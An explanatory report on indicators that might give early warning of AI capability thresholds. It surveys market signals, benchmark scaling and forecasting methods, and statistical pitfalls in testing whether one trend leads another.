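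Incidents should lag capability the most when the concern is misuse, because someone has to get access to the model, learn to use it and succeed. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5. This is weak evidence about what models can do, because a survey of individuals can miss attacks on companies, and safeguards can prevent misuse without making the underlying model less capable.

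A lagging measurement is good enough for some decisions. Sarma and colleagues would base help for displaced workers on observed job losses and wages. That delay is tolerable only if governments have already built the programmes, which can take years. For security measures, however, Sarma and colleagues would rely on demonstrated abilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it.

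### Narrowing the list

An indicator is most useful when it would behave differently under the scenarios an analyst is trying to tell apart. Steve Newman chose his indicators this way in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (early 2025). He described the slowest and fastest plausible paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, then looked for where they diverge.

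Rising benchmark scores do badly by this standard, because they also rise in his slow scenario, where AI excels at neat problems with clear answers and struggles with everything else. Bayes' rule shows how little they add:

P(fast | signal) = pF / (pF + (1 − p)S)

Here p is the probability of the fast path before the signal, and F and S are the chances of seeing the signal on the fast and slow paths. Suppose p is 30%. If scores have a 95% chance of rising on the fast path and 90% on the slow one, seeing them rise raises the probability of the fast path to 31%. If adoption beyond early enthusiasts has an 80% chance on the fast path and 20% on the slow one, seeing it raises the probability to 63%.

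Newman's list therefore favours signs that are hard to produce with narrow ability. It includes agents that resist trickery, real users handing over longer and longer tasks, adoption beyond enthusiasts, data centre spending that keeps growing geometrically, and at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models. He expected more or less all of them to show major progress in 2026 if AI was on a fast path. So far, spending has kept growing and OpenAI's researchers are handing over longer tasks, but the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The breakthrough count is the weakest indicator, because people will disagree about what qualifies and because scaling up existing methods might automate much of AI research without a breakthrough.

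He thought the most important indicator was how far AI speeds up AI research, and left it off his list because the public might never see it. Sarma and colleagues also rank it first among signs of a rapid gain in capability, and urge developers to track it in a standard format. They tie each indicator to a dispute it could help settle. For instance, the share of research tasks that AI performs is evidence of how suddenly capabilities could rise, and the depth of adoption is evidence of how quickly abilities spread through the economy.

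Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. Models have already passed professional exams and saturated tests that their designers meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once models cross them, and the right response depends on circumstances. The review does recommend triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. However, governments had mostly not promised to act when a model passed an exam, so their inaction is weak evidence of how a binding commitment would work.

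### Forecasts and market prices

Forecasts can also serve as indicators, and the direction they move is more informative than the dates themselves. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier AGI dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. Their ratings reflect how consistent and independent the evidence is, not whether it has proved accurate. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

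ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, so the researchers may have been reacting to a product they had already used. Such forecasts lag the abilities that impressed the forecasters, even if they lead the threshold. They can also lag because forecasters underestimate progress, as both AI experts and practised forecasters did on a mathematics benchmark in an exercise that began in 2021. Cotra is more hopeful about the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 100 to 200 experts and forecasters for detailed predictions over six months, a year and five years. Checking the short-range answers builds a track record that long-range forecasts of AGI can't yet have.

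Market prices update daily and cost people money when they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued since 2023 that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

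r = ρ + m + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%, and a 5% yearly risk of extinction would add another five percentage points.

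Long-term interest rates could give years of notice. If investors became convinced that growth would jump from 2% to 10% ten years from now, the 30-year rate would immediately rise to about 8%, the average of ten years at 3% and twenty at 11%. The ten-year rate would not change. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real rates had tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. They took the low long-term rates of early 2023 as a sign that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

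Critics doubt that a low rate shows so much. Investors may not have thought about AI, or may see little profit in a bet that could take decades to pay off. Workers who fear losing their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. If most of the gains went to a small number of owners, the typical saver would have no reason to expect their own consumption to grow faster. A high rate is ambiguous too, because government borrowing, central bank policy and debt for data centres can all raise it. A change in long-term rates is therefore best treated as a reason to look for other evidence.

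The rental price of chips is tied more closely to AI. Todd reports that it had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose 30% over four months in early 2026. An H100 rented for around $2 an hour at the time. He reasons that if AI could fully replace a remote office worker, the price might climb towards that worker's wage, roughly $50 an hour in the United States. A single popular product can cause a temporary shortage, so the rise would have to last before it was strong evidence of greater AI capability.

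### The candidates compared

The expected order in this table is relative to the first crossing of a capability threshold.

| Indicator | Mechanism | Expected order | Publication frequency | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre construction | Models need the capacity before they can use it | Up to two years or so before | Irregular, from permits and satellite images | Doesn't show what the capacity is for |
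| Capital spending | Pays for chips and buildings | Before | Quarterly, in company accounts | Mixes research with serving customers |
| Training compute | More computation has usually made better models | Before, though often known only at release | Estimates after each release | Gains can come from new methods instead |
| Algorithmic efficiency | The same ability needs less computation | Before, but visible afterwards | Occasional studies | Outsiders infer it from finished models |
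| Precursor skills | The full ability depends on them | Before, by an unknown interval | No regular schedule | Experts may misjudge what is necessary |
| Benchmark scores | Sample the ability directly | Shortly before or at the same time | Mostly at model releases | Saturation, and distance from real work |
| Agent use inside AI companies | Staff adopt what works, which may speed up research | Around the crossing, often before public release | Occasional disclosures | Measures effort more than progress |
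| Revenue | Customers pay for useful abilities | After | Quarterly for listed companies, irregular for others | Shifts in market share look like acceleration |
| Productivity | Workers produce more per hour | After | Quarterly statistics, occasional trials | Slow to appear, and self-reports run high |
| Incidents | Misuse follows access | After | Occasional polls and reports | Safeguards and under-reporting hide ability |
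| Expert forecasts | Pool many people's judgement | Before, but after earlier breakthroughs | Continuous on forecasting platforms, occasional for surveys | React to models already released |
| Real interest rates | Expected growth or extinction reduces saving | Years before, if investors are paying attention | Every trading day | Many other causes |
| Chip rental prices | Chips earn more as AI's work gains value | Around the crossing or after | Frequent market quotes | Temporary shortages look the same |

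## Reading early signals from models before a capability appears

Benchmark scores usually rise shortly before a model crosses a capability threshold, or at the same time, so they give little warning. Researchers have therefore looked for finer measurements that change while models still fail nearly every task. In favourable cases these could give several months' warning, though one of the best-known measurements works only in hindsight.

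### Why a score can stay near zero

Most benchmarks mark an answer as simply right or wrong. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the answer. If mistakes are independent, then:

score = p^L

On a ten-step task, raising the per-step success rate p from 60% to 80% lifts the score from 0.6% to 11%, and raising p to 95% lifts the score to 60%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the final score.

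*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this formula to challenge claims that large models had "emergent" abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lacked and that nobody could have predicted from them. The researchers tested four models in the GPT-3 family on arithmetic, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With right-or-wrong marking, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. When the researchers instead counted the errors within each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. A test with 100 questions will usually miss a success rate of one in 1,000, and adding more questions showed that even the smallest models succeeded occasionally.

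"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published claims that abilities jump suddenly as models get larger on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the score took account of how much probability the model gave the correct option.

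This suggested that a developer could get early warning just by choosing a better metric, but later work has cast doubt on that. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two sets of exam questions. Even the probability of the correct answer began to improve only once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where performance still jumps under finer metrics. It also points out that the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps can miss obvious ones, such as scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures jumped at the same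 point in training in very small models.

Chance may explain some of the remaining jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds to vary the models' starting values. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. The probability of learning it rose gradually with model size, even when performance seemed to jump in a series with one model of each size. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

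They found a similar split in a real language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly every run scored close to zero. With 10%, some runs stayed near zero while others reached 25%, the score for guessing, or better. With more than 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher. Much of this jump came from learning to answer in multiple-choice format, so it is weaker evidence about harder skills.

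Because a developer normally trains only one model at the largest size, it can't see how likely a model of that size is to cross a capability threshold. Two companies with the same computing power and methods might reach the threshold at different times by chance alone, so a forecast should give a probability at each scale rather than a single crossing point.

A finer metric can also measure the wrong thing. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models that scored 1.7% to 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. Ranking the models by how much probability each assigned to a correct worked solution matched their true order no better than chance. The same method did somewhat better on competition mathematics.

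### Success over many attempts

Another option is to keep the right-or-wrong test and let the model try repeatedly. "Pass@k" is the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, warns against estimating this from exactly k attempts, because the result is noisy. It recommends making a larger number of attempts, n, counting the successes, c, and calculating the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would include a success:

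estimated pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

Rare successes matter because developers usually finish a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes them more common. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which models after reinforcement learning did better than the "base" models before it when given few attempts, but the base models often caught up when given many. On this view, training could soon make a base model do reliably what it now does occasionally.

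Work from 2026 mostly supports this. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models saved at different stages of their initial training. Models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looked for reasoning steps that appeared in a trained model's correct solution but not in the base model's failed one. A human checker confirmed ten such steps in a random sample, and nine of them also appeared in the base model's other attempts.

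*AuXSpec* (2026) is a counterexample. Its models write formal specifications of what a program should do. Of roughly 300 problems, the model solved 33 only after reinforcement learning, having failed each of them in all 256 attempts before it. This doesn't prove that training created a new ability, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has only a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. But anyone relying on those attempts would have had no warning that the model would later solve these problems, about one in nine of the total.

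Repeated attempts work less well for agents because base models often can't format tool commands correctly, so they fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) avoids this problem by testing base models with material from trained agents' successful attempts. For ten pairs of base and trained models, the resulting rankings agreed closely with the trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. However, the method needs an agent that has already succeeded, so it can help predict which models will catch up but not when the first one will cross a threshold.

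Cost is another obstacle. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model, so 100 attempts would cost up to $500,000.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some failures are so rare that they appear only after release, when many more people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), an Anthropic-led paper, tries to predict these failures from a small test. For each query, it estimates the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. It then examines how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

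They found that the negative logarithm of the highest success probability among the queries tends to fall by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 succeeds 0.01% of the time and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. The negative logarithm (base 10) has halved, from 4 to 2. If it keeps halving, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will succeed 10% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 will succeed 32% of the time.

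The method fits a line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them in 34% of tests of the single most dangerous query, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

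This method measures the lead in queries, so converting it into time requires a rate of use. People would take three months to make 90,000 relevant attempts at 1,000 a day, but less than a day at 100,000 a day. The method also assumes that later queries resemble those in the test, whereas real attackers learn from their failures. It forecasts what an existing model will do under heavier use and doesn't predict when future models will gain new abilities.

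### Making the task easier

To forecast future models, researchers can make a task easy enough for weak models and then work back to the original task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this by fine-tuning models on example problems. Fine-tuning allowed weaker models to start succeeding, and the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. The researchers described the pattern with this formula:

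E(D) = A × (log D)^B + C

E is the training loss at which models begin to succeed, D is the number of examples, and A, B and C are constants fitted to the data. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, almost all of which still performed at chance level. They then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the actual loss on all four benchmarks. To test how far ahead they could forecast, they gradually removed the strongest of the small models from the fit. At best, the forecast worked for models trained with about four times as much compute.

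A lead in compute becomes a lead in months if compute grows at a steady rate:

lead in months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

Here k is the multiple of compute and g is the factor by which compute grows each year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. If better methods also doubled what each unit of compute achieves every year, g would be 10. For k = 4, the lead is about 10 months when g is 5 and 7 months when g is 10.

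| Benchmark | Reach in compute | Months at 5× a year | Months at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3× | 11 | 8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9× | 10 | 7 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3× | 6 | 4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9× | 5 | 3 |

If safeguards take four months to build, the lead time on CommonsenseQA leaves less than a month to spare at the slower rate and is too short at the faster one. These lead times are best cases, because the conversion counts from when the strongest model used in the forecast becomes available. A developer that fits the formula to small models while the large one is already training has only the rest of that training run to build safeguards.

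The margin of 0.1 nats is also wide. Snell and colleagues forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. That point was only about 0.15 nats beyond the existing 70-billion-parameter model, so an error small enough to count as a success in their tests could move a forecast date by months. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

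Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with hints. They showed a model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each word of its answer. More help raised scores smoothly, in much the same way as more training compute. In simplified form, their formula is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c))

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The small models' scores with hints determine the curve, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without help.

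The best test used Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way at different sizes. From models trained with at most 10^20 operations, the hint method forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across Delphi and four other model families, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

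By the conversion above, a thousandfold reach would give about four years of lead time at fivefold annual growth and three at tenfold, but nobody has shown such a reach beyond the frontier. Delphi is a single series of models trained with one method, and its largest model is far smaller than frontier models. The accuracy also depended on training several copies of most models from different random seeds. With one copy at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, which fits Zhao and colleagues' findings about luck.

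The headline results also leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, because forecasting zero would be trivial. Those cases matter for a warning system because they would show how often the method predicts an ability that doesn't appear.

### Signals inside the model

A developer can also look for a skill forming in a model's internal calculations. The best-known demonstration concerns "grokking", in which a model memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, learns the general rule. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a very small model on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12. They trained it on 30% of the possible sums and tested it on the rest.

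They examined the finished model and found that it turned each number into a rotation around a circle, combined the two rotations and read off the answer, using waves at five particular frequencies. They then went back through the saved versions of the model and measured the error with only those five frequencies kept, and the error on the training examples with those five removed.

The measures showed three stages of training. The model memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. From pass 1,400 to 9,400 it gradually built the general method, although its error on unseen sums hardly changed. That error fell sharply only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while the model discarded what it had memorised. The internal signal therefore began up to 8,000 passes before the sharp fall in error.

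That lead gave no usable warning, because the researchers needed the finished model to know which five frequencies to measure. Nanda and colleagues also say they could not predict when the change would happen. Little had changed by late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of such measures, and notes that researchers typically derive them at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages. These measures could become leading indicators if those found in one model also worked in its successors, but grokking in one tiny model can't show that they do.

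### Forecasting one benchmark from others

Analysts outside AI companies usually can't fine-tune a frontier model or inspect its internal calculations, but they can compare its published scores with those of other models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the standard benchmark results of 77 models from 21 families. Three weighted combinations of the benchmark scores accounted for about 97% of the differences between models, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The paper used these combinations to predict performance on harder tasks.

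"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that others had called emergent, combined benchmark scores predicted the stronger models' results much better than training compute did, even when the weaker models were only slightly better than chance. The paper published its formulas in May 2024, and their forecasts held up when checked that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The paper also predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent from weaker models, but only one or two models were left for that test.

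This method predicts a model's score on a hard task from its scores on easier ones, so the model must already exist. To predict a date, forecasters must also predict how the easier scores will rise over time. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of doing this on 38 models, repeatedly fitting each method to older models and testing it on newer ones. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

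| Route to the forecast | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through users' ratings of chatbots | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date worked best when combined with an intermediate measure of general ability, probably because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Pimpale and colleagues chose user ratings as this measure for their published forecasts because ratings were available for almost every frontier model.

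They forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected agents to match human experts on a set of machine learning research tasks around December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years is of little use to someone who needs a year to prepare. Some of their test periods lasted only two months, so good results there only weakly support forecasts a year or more ahead.

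### When the forecasts break down

All these forecasts assume that future models will resemble past ones enough for the old pattern to continue. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, broke that assumption. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted almost all their forecasts to earlier models, and warned that progress might therefore be faster than they predicted. Snell and colleagues tested only models that differed in size and amount of training data, so their formula may not apply to models trained in other ways. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that models with similar training compute can perform very differently because of the training they receive afterwards.

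Tools that people add later can bring a date forward too. With Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold using the same model solved 62.2%. Assuming that agents would keep using the simple scaffold moved the expected date for a 90% score from March 2026 to January 2028. Forecasters can't tell from measurements of the model alone what scaffold somebody will build for it next year, so they should state which tools they assume.

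Forecasts can also look better than they are when researchers design the forecasting method using the same models they test it on. Snell and colleagues compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks and reported results for the one that generally did best. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their curve after plotting all the models, including the large ones they later held out. Neither team fitted the final forecast directly to the models it was predicting, but both had seen those models' results while designing the method. *Prescriptive Scaling* cites earlier work showing that training models on test questions can also make scores appear more predictable.

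Ruan and colleagues' approach is the best protection, because they fixed their formulas before the new models came out. An analyst can do the same by publishing the fitted curve, the assumed tools and the range of dates, and leaving them unchanged when the next model arrives.

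## Testing whether one series leads another

An analyst can compare two data series, such as the top score on a benchmark over time and AI companies' revenue, to check whether changes in one regularly follow changes in the other. Economists' standard tests for this are designed for series that rise and fall. Most AI series only rise, and two steadily rising series are consistent with almost any lead time.

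### Correlation at different lags

The simplest test is cross-correlation. The analyst shifts one series in time, computes its correlation with the other, and repeats this for different shifts. For an indicator x and a target y, the correlation at lag k is:

r(k) = Σ (x(t − k) − x̄)(y(t) − ȳ) / √(Σ (x(t − k) − x̄)² × Σ (y(t) − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the periods compared, and r(k) runs from −1 to 1. If x leads y by three months, monthly data should give the highest correlation at k = 3. A peak at a negative k would suggest that y leads x.

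A high correlation at some lag doesn't show that x is useful for forecasting y, because y's own past may forecast it just as well. For example, revenue that grew last quarter will probably grow this quarter, so a benchmark that correlates with later revenue may not improve a forecast based on past revenue alone.

### The Granger test

The economist Clive Granger proposed a stricter test in 1969. A series x "Granger-causes" y if past values of x and y together forecast y better than past values of y alone. Despite its name, the test does not show that x causes y. It has three steps.

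1. Forecast y from its own last p values:
 y(t) = a₀ + a₁y(t − 1) + … + aₚy(t − p) + e(t)
2. Add the last p values of x and fit the equation again:
 y(t) = a₀ + a₁y(t − 1) + … + aₚy(t − p) + b₁x(t − 1) + … + bₚx(t − p) + u(t)
3. Compare the two sums of squared errors, R₁ from the first equation and R₂ from the second:
 F = ((R₁ − R₂) / p) / (R₂ / (n − 2p − 1))

Here n is the number of observations used. Adding x always reduces the squared errors a little, so the analyst compares F with the value it would exceed 5% of the time by chance alone. With two lags and 40 observations, x has to cut the squared errors by 16% to pass. With 12 observations it has to cut them by 58%, so the test can easily miss a real lead when the record is short.

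*Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality* measures the strength of the link by the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) gives the version for many series, in which the first equation already includes every other observed series. All these versions assume that the series are stationary, meaning that properties such as the average and variance stay the same over time, which is not true of a score that climbs every year.

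### Why steady trends hide the lead

Suppose that x and y both rise in straight lines, and that an analyst tries to explain y by the value of x some time L earlier:

x(t) = a + bt and y(t) = c + dt
α + βx(t − L) = α + βa − βbL + βbt
This equals c + dt for every L if β = d/b and α = c − ad/b + dL

The fit is perfect whatever L is, because changing L only changes the constant α. If y rises 5 points a year, increasing the lead from zero to two years adds 10 points to α and leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data provide no evidence for one lead over the other.

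The same holds for exponential growth, since a quantity that doubles at a steady rate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Training compute and time horizons have both grown roughly exponentially for long stretches. A chart that shows time horizons following compute by nine months would look just as good with a lag of three years.

### False relations between trending series

Trends also make unrelated series look connected. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911 and found a correlation of 0.95. The usual formula gives odds of many millions to one against such a result by chance. But that formula assumes that each year's figure is independent of the last, and both series had drifted downwards for decades.

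Some statisticians attributed the correlation to the "common influence" of time. Yule didn't accept that time could be a cause, and thought the correlation was a fluke that would vanish in a much longer record. To show how this could happen, he drew two identical waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation is zero over a whole cycle, but over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1. Lengthening the stretch makes little difference until it covers about half a cycle. Nobody knows how long a "cycle" would be in AI, but a few years of capability data could well be a short stretch.

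*Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (Granger and Newbold, 1974) measured how often the problem arises by simulating pairs of unrelated 50-value random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A test that should find a false relationship 5% of the time found one 76% of the time, and 96% of the time when there were five unrelated explanatory series instead of one.

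Neither more data nor more sophisticated measures of correlation solve the problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) examines distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. For unrelated random walks, this measure averaged 0.51 with 50 observations and 0.50 with 5,000.

Replacing the values with their ranks helps only a little. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) simulated pairs of unrelated 2,000-step series and found a Spearman rank correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 in 37% of them. Limiting false positives to 5% required raising the threshold from 0.044 to 0.81. Even that is too low for frontier series, because any two series that rise at every step have a rank correlation of exactly 1, whether or not they are related.

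### Differences and break dates

Only departures from the trend carry information about the lead. The usual way to isolate them is differencing, which replaces each value by its change since the previous period:

Δx(t) = x(t) − x(t − 1)

Taking differences preserves the bumps in a line, but a perfectly straight line has none, so every difference is the same and there is nothing to correlate. Suppose an indicator gains 3, 1, 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 1 and 4 points in successive quarters, and the target repeats each gain two quarters later. The table gives the correlations over the last eight quarters.

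| Lag tried (quarters) | Correlation of levels | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.69 |
| 2 (the true lead) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.22 |

The levels of the two series correlate almost perfectly at every lag, so a little measurement error would be enough to make the wrong lag look best. The correlation between their changes is clearly highest at a lag of two quarters.

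When Granger and Newbold used changes in their random walks instead of levels, false relationships fell to between 2% and 10% of cases. They also cite a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962. Its equation appeared to explain 99% of the variation when it used levels, but explained none when it used changes.

Differencing has drawbacks too. Granger and Newbold found that even after differencing, false relationships were about twice as common as they should be when each series was a random walk plus noise, which is a fair description of many test scores. They recommended building models with both levels and changes and comparing the results. They were also considering a more thorough method, which is to model each series from its own past and then look for links between the parts those models fail to predict.

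Differencing can also discard useful information. Two series may wander widely but never drift far apart, which economists call cointegration. The gap between them then helps forecast their next movements, but differencing removes it. Clements and Hendry (2008) explain in *Macro-Economic Forecasting and Modelling* that a model that uses the gap usually forecasts more precisely, but if the gap's normal size changes, its forecasts will keep moving back towards the old size. A model in differences can adapt to such a change without lasting bias.

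The analyst can also compare break dates, the dates when each series departs from its earlier trend. If x starts to rise faster at date T and y follows x with a lead time of L, y should start to rise faster at T + L. The bend helps identify L because its date doesn't depend on α, whereas adjusting α can hide a time shift in a straight line. To estimate L, the analyst fits two joined lines to each series, choosing the join date that minimizes the squared errors, and subtracts x's join date from y's. If each date is uncertain by three months either way and the errors are independent, the lead time is uncertain by about four months either way.

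The best-known break in AI trends is little help in testing whether one series leads another. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024, but both series include the same reasoning models, so similar break dates are unsurprising. Training compute has no clear matching break, so there is no date from which to measure its lead. Even a matching pair of breaks would give only one lead time and wouldn't show how much it varies.

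### Searching through many indicators

An analyst who doesn't know which indicator leads, or by how much, will probably try many combinations. Testing 20 indicators at 12 lags each takes 240 tests. At the 5% level, about 12 will pass by chance even if no indicator is related to the target. Testing each combination in levels, logarithms and changes raises the total to 720 tests and about 36 false positives.

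False passes tend to cluster at neighbouring lags. An indicator that passes by chance at a lag of five months will often pass at four and six as well, because the three tests use nearly the same data. The extra passes therefore add little evidence that the indicator leads.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 240 tests, an indicator would have to be significant at about the 0.02% level, so analysts with short records will rarely find one that passes. They are less likely to miss a real lead if they limit the list beforehand to indicators and lags with a plausible mechanism. The number of tests should still include everything they tried and dropped.

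Permutation tests estimate what chance alone could produce. The analyst shuffles one series many times, recomputes the correlation after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as high as the real one. If that happens k times in N shuffles, the probability is:

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

Shuffling works only if the order of the observations doesn't matter. It destroys any trend, so a series with a trend will look unusual next to its shuffled versions. Zhu and Xie tested this on pairs of unrelated random walks, with 199 shuffles each. They found a false relationship in 94% of pairs with 100 observations and in all pairs with 500 or 2,000. When they shuffled the changes between observations instead of the observations themselves, the rate fell to about 5%, as it should.

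Surrogate-data tests use artificial series that keep the features a shuffle would destroy, such as trends. For AI scores, the analyst could simulate pairs of unrelated series with the same average growth and typical jumps as the real ones. The analyst should then run the whole search, with all 20 indicators and 12 lags, on each artificial data set and record only the best correlation. The best real correlation passes if it is higher than 95% of the best artificial ones. This accounts for both the trends and the number of combinations searched, though the result depends on how realistic the artificial series are.

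Another option is to rotate one series of changes, moving values from the end to the beginning, which mostly preserves their order. This needs a long record, because 16 quarters allow only 15 rotations. The lowest possible probability is then 1 in 16, or 6.25%, so no indicator could pass at the 5% level.

Researchers check benchmark forecasts against held-out data, and an analyst can test an apparent lead the same way. The analyst chooses the indicator, the lag and the equation using data up to some date, then forecasts the later period with and without the indicator. If the indicator doesn't improve the forecasts, the apparent lead was probably a product of searching through indicators, lags and equations. The later data can be used for only one such test, because an analyst who changes the lag after seeing the result has made those data part of the search.

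Economists' leading indicators have a mixed record on later data. As a group, the leading indicators on a 1950 list kept leading at the business-cycle turning points after 1948. But Clements and Hendry report that research from the early 1990s found composite leading indexes disappointing outside the period used to build them.

### Common causes and changing leads

A lead can pass all these checks without showing that x affects y. Suppose extra computing power raises test scores three months later and revenue nine months later. Scores will then lead revenue by six months and may well pass a Granger test, even if they have no effect on revenue. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) gives the same warning about brain signals that share a common driver.

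The remedy is to add compute to both equations and check whether scores still improve the forecast. Economists once thought Granger tests had established that changes in the money supply lead changes in income. But according to a summary by the econometricians Kilian and Lütkepohl, quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the result weakened when researchers added more variables, and it depended heavily on how they removed the trend. A missing third variable could hide a real link as well as create a false one.

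Adding compute to the equations may not show whether AI scores lead revenue, because compute and scores have grown together so closely that their effects can barely be separated in a short record. Revenue also pays for compute, so a Granger test might show that scores and revenue each lead the other, and both results could be correct.

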